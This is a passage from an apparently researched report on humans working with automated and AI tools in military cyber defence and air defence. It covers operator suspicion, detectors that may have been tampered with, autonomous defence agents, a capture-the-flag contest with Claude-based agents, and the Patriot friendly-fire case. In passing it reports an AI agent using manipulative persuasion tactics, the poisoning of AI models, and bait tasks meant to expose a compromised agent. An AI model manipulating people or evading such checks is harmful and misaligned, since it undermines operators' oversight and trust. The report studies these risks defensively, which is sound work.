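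In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Pfaff does not test this claim experimentally, but it fits the effect of assertive wording described earlier.

### Attribution without an answer key

A unit can seldom check whether its tools and analysts have attributed an intrusion to the right group, because it seldom learns who was responsible. Intruders rarely confess, and many have a reason to imitate someone else. Confirmation may come years later from a defector, a court case or another agency's secret source, and the analyst who made the judgement may never hear of it. The confirmed cases are also unrepresentative, since careless groups are easier to catch.

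Forecasts are easier to score because the predicted event either happens or doesn't. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which people trade on the outcome of events. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth, and reading the reports did not make readers more accurate on average. But the researchers had to ask five outside analysts what probabilities the reports implied, and *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) argued that the conclusion was premature. Researchers disagreed about accuracy even though they knew the outcomes, so a unit that doesn't know them will struggle to measure it.

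It would also need many cases. Suppose a unit judges 20 attributions 63 percent likely to be correct and eventually confirms whether each one was. Even if the figure is exactly right, the share that proves correct could easily range from about 42 to 84 percent. Narrowing that range to five points either side of 63 percent would take about 360 cases with confirmed answers.

A wrong attribution can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Once an analyst attributes the depot intrusion to Group X, the database may list the intruder's tools as Group X's, and the next intrusion with those tools then looks like a strong match. Several reports may agree because they all rely on that one mistaken entry. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which a biased model influences what an agency collects and the new data then increases the model's confidence.

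A unit can still test parts of the chain. Investigators can examine the maintenance server to see whether the contact took place, and an exercise team can imitate a known group to see whether analysts name it too readily. The unit can also store each attribution with its probabilities and supporting evidence, not just the group's name. If someone later disproves the claim that Group X owned the outside server, analysts will need that record to find and correct every assessment that relied on it.

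## Operators who must suspect their own system

In most experiments so far, the software was wrong by accident. A military unit also has to consider whether an enemy caused an error, because an intruder who reaches the unit's own tools can make them fail at a chosen moment and hide the failure. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) recounts how Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, replayed normal readings to the plant's operators.

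Tests of US weapon systems suggest that operators often don't consider an attack at all. Nextgov's *GAO* (2018), on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes a test in which a team forced a weapon system to reboot and nobody noticed an attack "because unexplained crashes were normal for the system." Lawfare's *Summary* of the audit adds that another team worked undetected for several weeks, even after it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. WRAL quotes a case in which the intrusion detector correctly identified the testers, but operators ignored its warnings because it always showed red.

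### Suspicion and low trust

The operators of the crashing system probably did not trust it much, but they were not suspicious. In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) define suspicion as simultaneously being uncertain about what is going on, thinking that someone may mean harm, and putting mental effort into finding explanations. On this account, trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it.

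An analyst with low trust in a detector has already concluded that it is badly made and ignores it, but sees no ill intent. A suspicious analyst is still undecided, and asks why the detector gave this answer at this time and who would benefit from it.

*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, includes a questionnaire that also separates suspicion from paranoia. In this scheme, paranoia involves no uncertainty. In one item, an unfamiliar online bookshop takes a payment but sends no confirmation. The trusting answer is to wait a few days. The suspicious answers are to wonder whether the card details are in danger and to contact the shop. The paranoid answer is to be certain that the money is gone and to cancel the card.

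Suspicion and low trust are harder to separate in measurements. The same report describes an experiment in which 261 students chose routes for a simulated military convoy with advice from an automated system. The researchers warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked it. Some students received only good advice, some only bad advice, and the rest a mixture. The researchers expected the mixture to cause the most suspicion because it left the most uncertainty, but the students who received only bad advice were the most suspicious. The researchers' questionnaire may therefore have measured dissatisfaction with a poor tool as well as suspicion. The result is also a concern for defenders, because a carefully corrupted tool would presumably give good advice most of the time and so might arouse less suspicion.

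### Thirty-two officers and a truck

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to military practice. Thirty-two air force officers each worked through eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle that might be under cyber-attack. An automated detection aid called the Sentinel could alert them, but in some scenarios it missed an attack and in others it gave a false alarm.

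Slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2016), a university network sponsored by the US Defense Department, describe the set-up in more detail. The vehicle was a remote-controlled truck at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, and the scenarios ranged from a training mission in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. The researchers measured perceived uncertainty, perceived malicious intent and suspicion, along with workload, perceived consequences and decision time. They scored performance by how desirable the officer's response was and how long it took.

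Greater suspicion was associated with worse performance. Officers became more suspicious when an alert was combined with an actual attack, but not when there was only an alert. When the Sentinel raised a false alert, 95.3 percent of responses were highly desirable. When it missed an attack, officers grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer. Their decisions also varied widely, with 17.2 percent of responses rated less desirable and 21.9 percent classed as over-reliance on the system.

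These percentages are all consistent with a total of 64 responses, which would mean two scenarios of each kind per officer. If so, 3 of 64 responses to false alerts fell short of highly desirable, compared with 25 of 64 responses to missed attacks (assuming the two categories don't overlap). An alert gave the officers something definite to check, but when Sentinel missed an attack, it looked the same as when there was no attack.

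Suspicion was linked to poor performance but may not have caused it. An attack without an alert is a hard problem, which could both make officers suspicious and lead them to worse decisions. The scoring also penalized suspicion, because looking for other explanations takes time and slow responses scored lower. A better test would give every officer the same scenario and tell a random half that an intruder might be present. Researchers could then compare how many attacks each half caught and how often each half interrupted a mission unnecessarily.

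Even the effect on speed is unclear. Gay's doctoral dissertation on the research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Taken literally, that means suspicious officers were faster, but the article describes them as slower when the Sentinel missed an attack. The dissertation helps explain the result for alerts. It treats an alert as a prompt to search more widely, and what officers find may make them suspicious.

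Measuring suspicion may also have influenced the officers. To compare scenarios, the researchers had to ask about suspicion repeatedly, and being asked whether something seems wrong could make a person think so. Calhoun and colleagues asked each student only once for this reason. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people answering test questions with AI help made about equally accurate decisions whether or not they had to report their trust. This offers some reassurance, although a question about trust does not suggest that an enemy may be present.

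### When the alerts stop

In an invented example, a sensor at a small base normally raises about five alerts an hour at night, but raises none between two and three o'clock. A network should produce some harmless alerts even when nobody is attacking it, so the absence of an attack isn't enough to explain the missing alerts. The innocent explanation is that nothing triggered the sensor's rules, perhaps because a nightly job failed to run. The sensor may also have broken down, or someone may have tampered with it.

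Suppose that over about eleven years a base's sensor is silent for 1,000 hours because nothing triggered its rules, 100 because of faults and 1 because of tampering. The chance that any given silent hour is due to tampering is then 1 in 1,101, or about 0.1 percent. An intruder who controls the sensor may also control its status page, so the analyst needs evidence from another source to refine that estimate.

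| Explanation | A second sensor on the same traffic | Comparison of the silent sensor's software with a protected copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing triggered the rules | Also silent | Same |
| Fault | Shows events that should have raised alerts | Usually the same |
| Tampering | Shows events that should have raised alerts | Usually different |

If the second sensor shows such events, the analyst can discard the first explanation. That leaves 100 faults and 1 case of tampering, so the chance of tampering is about 1 percent. The comparison with the protected copy has to run from a separate computer. Suppose it finds a difference in 90 percent of tampering cases, but also in 2 percent of faults, because colleagues sometimes change a setting without recording it. A difference would then raise the chance of tampering to 0.9 in 2.9, or about 31 percent, while no difference would lower it to about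 0.1 percent.

Even after two suspicious results, a colleague's unrecorded change is more likely than an intruder, but a 31 percent chance of an intruder easily justifies waking an investigator. Restarting the sensor first would be a mistake. A restart may fix an ordinary fault, but it may also temporarily stop the tampering and erase the traces, in which case the unit would record another unexplained crash.

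Stuxnet is the harder case because the plant's operators saw normal readings. A unit that checks its tools only when they behave oddly would miss such tampering, so some checks have to run on a schedule.

### The price of staying suspicious

With these figures, the base has about 96 silent hours a year, and checking them all at ten minutes each takes 16 hours. If the analysts instead doubted every verdict their software gave and spent two extra minutes on each of 300 alerts, they would lose ten hours in a single shift. They would also be neglecting good advice nearly every time, which is the disuse described earlier.

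People may not be able to stay suspicious for long. In the convoy experiment, some students had to choose a route within 15 seconds, do a calculation for each route, or both. Suspicion generally fell as workload rose, although workload explained only about 3 percent of the variation in suspicion. Calhoun and colleagues also mention preliminary findings from a study of about 370 people, in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. Operators ordered to stay suspicious would probably become less so within a shift, and sooner on a busy one.

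In a small experiment in the same report, with 31 participants, people became more suspicious after a group discussion, particularly when a member planted by the researchers voiced suspicion. Shared suspicion could help a watch team whose tool has been corrupted, but one persuasive sceptic could also turn a team against a sound tool.

Gay and colleagues say that military operators normally learn to trust their systems. This is reasonable because a crew that rechecks every instrument will be late, and most equipment failures really are accidents. The Air Force has considered choosing more suspicious operators. In a 2020 thesis, *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors Through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index*, Strang describes suspicion as a key focus in developing an entrance examination for cyber careers. The truck experiment gives little support for selecting for suspicion, because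 the more suspicious officers did worse. A unit would do better to specify which events require a check and make the check quick.

### A second sensor

The Sentinel is one design response to this problem. SERC's *System Aware Cybersecurity* (2015) describes a separate monitor that looks for illogical behaviour in a physical system and helps reconfigure that system. The monitor typically has many more security features than the main system could economically include. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned drone experiment in which the Sentinel runs on a different computer from the ground control system. In the scenario, malicious software changes a drone's route while the pilot's display conceals the change, so a pilot without a second source of information would have nothing to check the display against.

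Separate hardware isn't enough to make two sensors independent. If each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year and the chances are unrelated, an intruder controls both in about 1 year in 10,000. If one administrator account controls both and has a 0.5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, an intruder controls both in at least 1 year in 200, which is fifty times as often. Shared updates or a shared supplier create the same weakness.

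The order in which the sensors work also matters. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, suggested in 2017 that programme managers could still use detectors that "cry wolf" by arranging them in tiers. A second detector that examines only what the first has flagged would reduce false alerts using few resources. But it would miss tampering that silences the first detector, because it would receive nothing to examine. To catch this, the second detector has to examine the traffic directly, and someone then has to deal with its false alerts too.

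### Signs of integrity

Another approach is to show operators evidence that a tool and its data are still what they should be. SERC's *Technical Report Released* (2018) describes work on assuring the validity of the most critical data needed to control a weapon. For software, the usual method is to compute a short code from the installed files and compare it with the code for the approved version. The result is either a match or a mismatch, which a tired operator can use more easily than a second sensor reading that must be weighed against other evidence.

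A match proves only that nobody has changed the files since approval. It does not reveal whether an intact tool is receiving false data, or whether an opponent poisoned an AI model before the unit approved it, a danger that officials have also raised. *DASH* (2025), a framework with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory, tests behaviour by giving members of a human-machine team "bait tasks" meant to expose a compromised vehicle, AI agent or human analyst before the team's performance suffers. This could catch compromises that a file comparison misses, but a tool that goes wrong only in rare circumstances may pass every bait task.

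Operators also need to confirm that a repair worked. The pilots in Kim and colleagues' plan could reload the original flight plan, fly manually, land the drone or ignore the alert. For some options, the Sentinel predicted how long recovery would take and how much of the system would work afterwards, with a margin of error. Pilots could then choose to test the repaired system, which Kim and colleagues expected would make them more confident. A pilot may well skip the test on an urgent mission, such as the search for wounded soldiers in their scenario.

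### Drills with compromised tools

Kim and colleagues report from earlier work that operators without dedicated preparation don't respond to a detected attack in time or choose recovery options reliably. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), which covers the follow-up experiment with pilots, says standard training may not fix this because military cybersecurity training has conventionally taught well-defined procedures, while attacks on a vehicle's systems are rare and take many forms. In a simulator, pilots can experience the symptoms of many attacks without risking a mission, and can practise staying suspicious when there is no alert.

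*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested warnings that an AI agent was using manipulative tactics. The warnings significantly reduced how far the agent shifted people's beliefs. Warned participants rated the agent's good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 without warnings. Their view of its ability fell less, and their intention to rely on its advice changed less than their opinion of it. An operator could therefore learn that an adviser is compromised, think badly of it and still follow some of its recommendations. After such a warning, a unit would be safer disconnecting the adviser than leaving operators to discount its advice. The experiment tested persuasion, not network defence. The warning also has to come from a source that the intruder does not control.

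Trust in AI in general also fell during that study, both among people who had received warnings and among those who learned of the manipulation only afterwards. A drill with a corrupted tool could likewise leave operators doubting sound tools the next day. If the tool is corrupted in every drill, an operator can get a perfect score by rejecting all its advice. Instructors could leave the tool intact in half of the drills, without saying which, and count both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice as errors.

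## Autonomous agents beside human defenders in exercises, games and competitions

In October 2017, a NATO research group met in Prague to discuss software that could defend military networks largely by itself. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) presents the group's argument that malware was getting better at acting and adapting without instructions, while defenders still handled advanced attacks mostly by hand. The group wanted agents that would patrol a network and respond far faster than a person can, before malware did serious damage or destroyed the agents.

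Their other reason was that an agent on a vehicle or missile may lose its connection, or its unit may be keeping radio silence. Faster human review wouldn't help, because the agent can't reach a reviewer. But the group warned that autonomy brings "difficult challenges of trust and control by humans".

### Agents that can't always ask

In one design from the workshop, the agent tries several ways of reaching a decision in turn. It first looks for a pattern it learned before deployment. If nothing matches well enough, it can apply what it has learned since, provided it has the time and power. Next, it asks a human operator, but only if it has a working connection and time to wait for an answer. Otherwise, it estimates what different actions would lead to a few moves ahead. As a last resort, it uses the fail-safe its designers chose.

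The operator therefore sees only cases that the agent couldn't resolve through learning, and never sees the most urgent of those. In a fast attack on a convoy that is out of radio contact, the agent would make some of the hardest decisions alone.

Kott and colleagues also describe actions that give the operator different amounts of say. The operator can't override reflexes and may never hear about them. Other routines wait for an order, or follow a default that the operator knows in advance and can cancel if communications allow. Some plans can't go ahead without outside information, such as targeting data from a satellite. An unreported reflex is at level 10 on the ten-level scale, where the operator is neither in the loop nor on it. People can control reflexes only before the mission, when they decide which actions to include.

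The group judged how much freedom an agent should have by comparing the harm it could do, and how far that harm could spread, with the need for it. Agents that each behave sensibly can still do harm together. Suppose each gateway on a network learns to slow down when one source suddenly sends much more traffic. In an emergency, all the gateways may slow down at once, just when people most need the network. Testing a single gateway would not reveal this.

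### Six teams in Tallinn

*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a prototype agent in Tallinn with six teams. Each team had to monitor a simulated microgrid, a small local power system that supported its network, and had a list of objectives that included stopping the other teams from achieving theirs. The researchers gave the prototype to three teams, picked at random. They measured total system uptime and collected the teams' own reports.

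In their conclusion, Blakely and colleagues say testing showed where further development could improve the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators, but they do not claim a gain in uptime.

With only three teams on each side, the comparison could hardly have shown more. Three teams can be picked from six in 20 ways, so even if the agent had no effect, the teams using it would rank as the top three in one trial in 20 on average, and as the bottom three equally often. A test that uses only the teams' ranks and looks for a difference in either direction therefore cannot produce a p-value below 0.10, twice the usual limit of 0.05. A test on the uptime figures could reach that limit, but only if the two averages differed by about 2.3 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much teams vary.

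The teams also competed, so one team's result could affect another's. If the agent freed staff to hinder rival teams, the teams without it might lose uptime even if the agent had protected nothing.

Uptime also measures only part of defence. It falls when an agent disconnects an infected controller, even if that is the right decision, and it may stay perfect when an agent misses an intruder copying files. The teams' own reports could help explain such cases, but every team presumably knew whether it had the agent, and opinions of a prototype may reflect how it feels to use more than how well it defends. With so few teams, a log of every action the agent took, and whether operators noticed, accepted or reversed it, would probably be more informative than uptime or the teams' reports.

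### A defender that remembers

A computer game can put many more people through the same attack. *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, used a game in which the player defends a small network. The screen lists each computer with its latest activity and whether an intruder is known to have compromised it. In each turn, the player monitors the network, analyses a computer, removes malicious code or restores a computer from backup, then sees how many points were lost in that turn.

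The game has two scripted attackers. "Beeline" starts with knowledge of the network and goes straight to its target, while "Meander" tries to take control of every computer and stay hidden.

Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024), in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, compared human players with an agent that decides by recalling similar past cases. Each of its memories holds a situation, the action it took and the result. The agent values an action as

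value = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … ,

where each *x* is a remembered result of that action and each *p* is the probability of recalling it. Memories fade with time, and some randomness affects which ones come back. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the agent has to choose between restoring a suspicious server and removing the malicious code. Restoring has always lost 1 point, so its value is −1. Removing the code lost nothing in two remembered cases but lost 10 points in a third, because the intruder survived. If the agent recalls the third case with a probability of 0.2, removal is worth −2, and the agent restores the server. When that probability falls to 0.05 as the memory fades, removal is worth −0.5, and the agent switches to it, even though the attacker hasn't changed. This kind of memory may make the agent behave more like a person, but it can also make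 the agent underrate rare attacks.

In the experiment, 120 people each played seven games of 25 turns against one of the attackers. Simulated agents played 2,000 games each. At first, both people and agents lost more points to Beeline than to Meander, but they also improved more against Beeline. The people learned much faster, since they improved within only seven games.

The agent and the players were similar on average, but individual players may have made quite different choices from the agent. Du and colleagues left that question for later work. It is also unclear whether a military unit would want a teammate that makes decisions like its operators. Such an agent might be easier to predict, but it would add little as a second opinion if it made the same mistakes as the person beside it.

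### Forecasts of the attacker's next move

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, cite a 2025 experiment from the same laboratory on people working with cognitive agents. Their own experiment tested more limited help, a forecast of the attacker's moves. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one of six computers to guard and a learning program chose one to attack. The attack succeeded if the player had guarded a different computer. The score was the value-weighted share of the network's data that stayed safe.

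The players were 80 people with jobs in software or IT, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All saw the possible payoffs and, after each round, what the attacker had done. Half also saw how the attack was likely to proceed, shown as probabilities on the network diagram. The display did not recommend which computer to guard.

Players with forecasts protected 85.9 percent of the data on average, compared with 85.3 percent for players without them. The difference was not statistically reliable, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 points in favour of no forecasts to 1.9 points in favour of forecasts.

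With 40 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, at least 0.63 standard deviations. The observed effect was about 0.22 standard deviations, and an equal chance of detecting an effect that small would require roughly 325 people per group. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Aref and colleagues did not randomly assign people to them. They posted the two games as separate tasks on the same morning, and workers chose which to accept.

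The scoring also left little room for improvement. The attacker could compromise only one of six computers in each round, so a player who guarded computers at random against a random attacker would still protect about 86 percent of the data. The players scored about the same, but their attacker became less random as the game went on. It made about two-thirds of its moves at random in the first ten rounds, when no forecast could have helped much, and only 8 percent in the last ten. The forecast group's lead was larger in the last 20 rounds, at 1.5 to 1.8 points, but still unreliable.

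Sessions with forecasts were shorter, averaging 378 seconds instead of 460. Players may have used the forecasts to judge more efficiently, or they may have followed them without thinking. Aref and colleagues suggest that occasional wrong forecasts could show which explanation is right, because players who simply follow the forecasts would then do worse.

The clearest result was that players' choices depended on whether their last defence had succeeded. They guarded the same computer again about 27 to 36 percent of the time after a success but only 8 to 13 percent of the time after a failure, compared with the 17 percent expected from random choice. The automated defenders in the study showed no comparable pattern. An attacker that noticed this habit could strike the computer a player had just stopped guarding, and an agent might help by warning the player about the habit.

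### A contest with real puzzles

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examined AI that does much more of the work, in a 24-hour "capture the flag" contest on a university campus. Teams in such contests solve security puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or getting into a deliberately vulnerable website, to find hidden pieces of text, called flags, which they submit for points. The 17 puzzles were new, so no model could have been trained on the answers.

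Forty-one of the 95 competitors joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. They could use a chat assistant that ran on any of three Claude models.

Before the contest, 80 percent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and many expected to refine solutions with it. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". As the contest went on, teams handed larger parts of the work to the AI. Most participants had also said they preferred to understand commands before running them. But the median time between the AI suggesting a command and the user replying with its output was 23 seconds, and users rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions after review.

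Participants trusted the AI's output less after the contest than before. They complained of faulty reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work. As with the Army aviators, participants' stated trust was a poor guide to their behavior. Tang and colleagues surveyed them only before and after the contest, so the surveys can't show whether people kept delegating after they had lost trust or lost trust because the AI had done delegated work badly.

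The researchers also gave the puzzles to autonomous agents, which chose their own steps and ran their own commands. They combined four agent programs with the same three Claude models, making 12 entries on a separate scoreboard. The best entry earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The next two would have come third and fifth. The best entry ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use.

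Reporting the best of 12 entries makes the agents look better than they were overall, and each agent had up to three attempts at every puzzle. The program that came second scored only 1,100 points when it used the weakest model. Many of the human competitors were also beginners, though the winning human team still beat every agent. Stronger models have appeared since, so agents would probably place at least as well today.

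### Who held up the work

Tang and colleagues blame much of the human teams' difficulty on poor instructions and missing context. People and agents had access to the same models, so the models can't explain the gap between them. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27 percent for those with little experience.

The assistant's design probably contributed too. It suggested commands that the user had to run before pasting back the results, whereas the autonomous agents did this themselves. Relaying 200 commands at 23 seconds each takes more than an hour. The person who wrote the puzzles reviewed some of the logs and described users as an interface between the AI and the computer who didn't seem to assess the steps, which would mean they slowed the AI down without correcting it.

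Other participants did contribute. One high-scoring team told the assistant that "there appears to be intentional delay in server ping response", which helped direct the work. One of the complete beginners asked the assistant to explain concepts, used the answers to set it better tasks and finished second in that group.

Some low-scoring teams submitted the same puzzle repeatedly, hoping for a lucky answer. These requests succeeded 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices' tasks overall. People repeat a request mainly after the first attempt has failed, and those puzzles tend to be harder, so the lower rate doesn't prove that repetition was a bad strategy.

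In a contest, a wrong guess does little harm, and the flag confirms a right one. Network defence offers no such confirmation. An agent that isolates five computers to find one intruder cuts off four innocent users, and may not learn which four. The agents' high rank is therefore better evidence of their skill at finding weaknesses, where success is easy to verify, than of their skill at deciding how to respond to an intrusion. Offensive units may be able to use the agents' ability to find weaknesses sooner than defensive units can.

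People and agents also found different puzzles hard. Human teams solved about 10 percentage points more of the puzzles that required working out what a compiled program does. But on one logic puzzle, about 92 percent of the agent entries succeeded, compared with 44 percent of human teams. Tang and colleagues propose that an agent should do most of the work while a person occasionally steers and checks it, but they did not test that arrangement.

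### One faulty drone among four

An operator who supervises several agents may lose trust in all of them when one fails, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. The best military evidence comes from outside cyber operations and suggests that experienced operators may resist this effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by US Air Force researchers in which 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a simulator. In each, they watched four drones for errors and chose one to carry out a strike. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone.

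The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other drones, although it increased the pilots' workload. The researchers also gave the drones different names and apparent capabilities, but this made no detectable difference. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss of trust, and Joseph Lyons, who led the study, said that other researchers need to replicate it.

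The pilots were looking for unusual behaviour and could compare four drones. An operator has much less to see when a defensive agent wrongly closes an alert. Judging each unit separately also makes sense only if each fails for its own reasons. Suppose four defensive agents run on the same model and one misses an intruder. If a local setting caused the mistake, the other three are as reliable as before. If the model caused it, all four will probably miss the same intruder. An operator who knows that half of such mistakes come from the model would be right to trust the other three somewhat less, because there is at least a 50 percent chance that they share the fault.

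The same problem affects a safeguard that Kott and colleagues suggest, in which three versions of an agent vote on the next action. If each is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. A shared weakness removes that benefit, as with the paired sensors described earlier, and a unanimous vote may then make operators more confident than they should be. A supervisor's screen should therefore show which agents share a model, instructions or data.

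Operators also have to learn what each agent does well. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor et al., 2025) compared ways of teaching this in another experiment outside cyber. Sixty people from a university, nearly all regular video game players, flew simulated reconnaissance missions with an AI-controlled aircraft. One group first read a six-page description of the agent, another flew a practice round with it, and the rest received only basic instructions.

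Participants valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and where it was stronger than they were. For example, the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send it close to enemy weapons. Those who had read the description adopted such strategies fastest, but they became more cautious, which kept them from reaching high scores. Those who had practised took more risks and experimented more, but understood less about how the agent worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with practice. Most participants found the agent's exact formulas too complex to use during play, so a cyber unit's guide should probably leave them out.

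### When a person improves on the agent

To show that people and an agent do better together than either does alone, a study has to measure the people alone, the agent alone and the two together. None of the cyber studies here did this with an agent that takes actions.

| | People without AI help | Agent alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO trial, six teams | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon, 120 players | Yes | Yes | No |
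| Aref and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Forecasts only |
| Tang and colleagues | No | Yes | Chat assistant |

Evidence from other fields is discouraging. Aref and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that combinations of people and AI did not on average beat the better of the two, mainly on tasks that involved decisions. Many of the teams may still have succeeded, but the finding is a reason not to assume that adding a person helps.

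A simple calculation shows why it may not. Let *a* be the share of the agent's decisions that are right. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions but spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Together they are right in

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of cases. The reviewer improves on the agent only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer has to be nine times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. For a 99 percent agent, the ratio is 99.

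A reviewer who corrects half of an agent's errors and spoils 3 percent of its right decisions would raise the accuracy of an agent that is right 80 percent of the time to about 88 percent, but would lower that of an agent that is right 99 percent of the time to about 97 percent. The real result could be worse, because people find fewer errors when errors are rare.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. If a few of the agent's actions could stop a fuel shipment, having a person review only those actions might prevent more harm than it caused, even with a 99 percent agent. A person can also supply facts that the agent lacks, as the competitor who noticed the server's delay did. Choosing which puzzles to give the agent would help too, if the person can tell which ones suit it.

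Having a person review an agent's proposals gives intruders more time. Suppose an agent proposes to isolate 100 computers, 95 of which really contain an intruder. A person takes ten minutes to review each proposal and stops four of the five mistakes, without stopping any correct isolation. The reviews give intruders an extra 950 minutes in all, or about four hours for each mistake stopped. They are worthwhile only if a mistaken isolation does more harm than an intruder moving freely for that long. That might be true of a server supporting a fuel shipment in progress, if the intruder is slowly copying files. It probably isn't true of an ordinary laptop, or of most computers if the malware copies itself within minutes.

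A unit could therefore let the agent isolate laptops by itself, with a person able to reverse the action, but require approval before it isolates any of a short list of servers. Someone who knows the operation would have to keep the list current, because a server that matters during a fuel shipment may not matter the next day. The unit also has to decide what the agent does with those servers when it can't reach anyone. Kott and colleagues found no fail-safe that suits every case, so they wanted people to choose one for each mission before the agent goes into service.

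## Patriot and Aegis: similar automation under different rules and training

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with weapons that can fire without a command from a person. The US Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, assess which are threats and guide interceptors towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two systems and argues that the Army's rules and training favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured those of its sailors. Both services have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

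The two systems offer crews much the same choices (a "track" is an object that the radar is following):

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Software picks out threats, a person fires | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
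| Software fires, a person can stop it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The person is in the loop in the third row and on the loop in the fourth. Because the machines are so alike, comparing Patriot and Aegis is useful for studying organisations. But the services also faced different threats in different wars, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rules and training as an experiment could.

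### One minute to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), when the second aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the criteria that Patriot's software used to recognise an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

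The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the software's classification and the aircraft's destruction, and the crew's decision took up only part of that time.

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon by itself, like the screen that shows an analyst only "Benign, 96%", shows a conclusion without the evidence for it.

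The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of them outside the Patriot crew's control. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have been tailored to the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning, so the aircrew would not have known to follow the procedures for flying without it.

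The board also blamed doctrine and training. The Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. If so, another crew in the same position would probably have fired too. McCarthy (2013) warns in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that accident inquiries often stop once they find an operator who broke a procedure, but in this case the procedure itself led to the shooting.

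### Automatic by default

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The reason, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, was that crews have very little time once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design but found it a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, all or nearly all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

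The base-rate problem from intrusion detection also applies here. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, even though Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The share of false alarms may have been much higher for anti-radiation missiles, since the board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with one.

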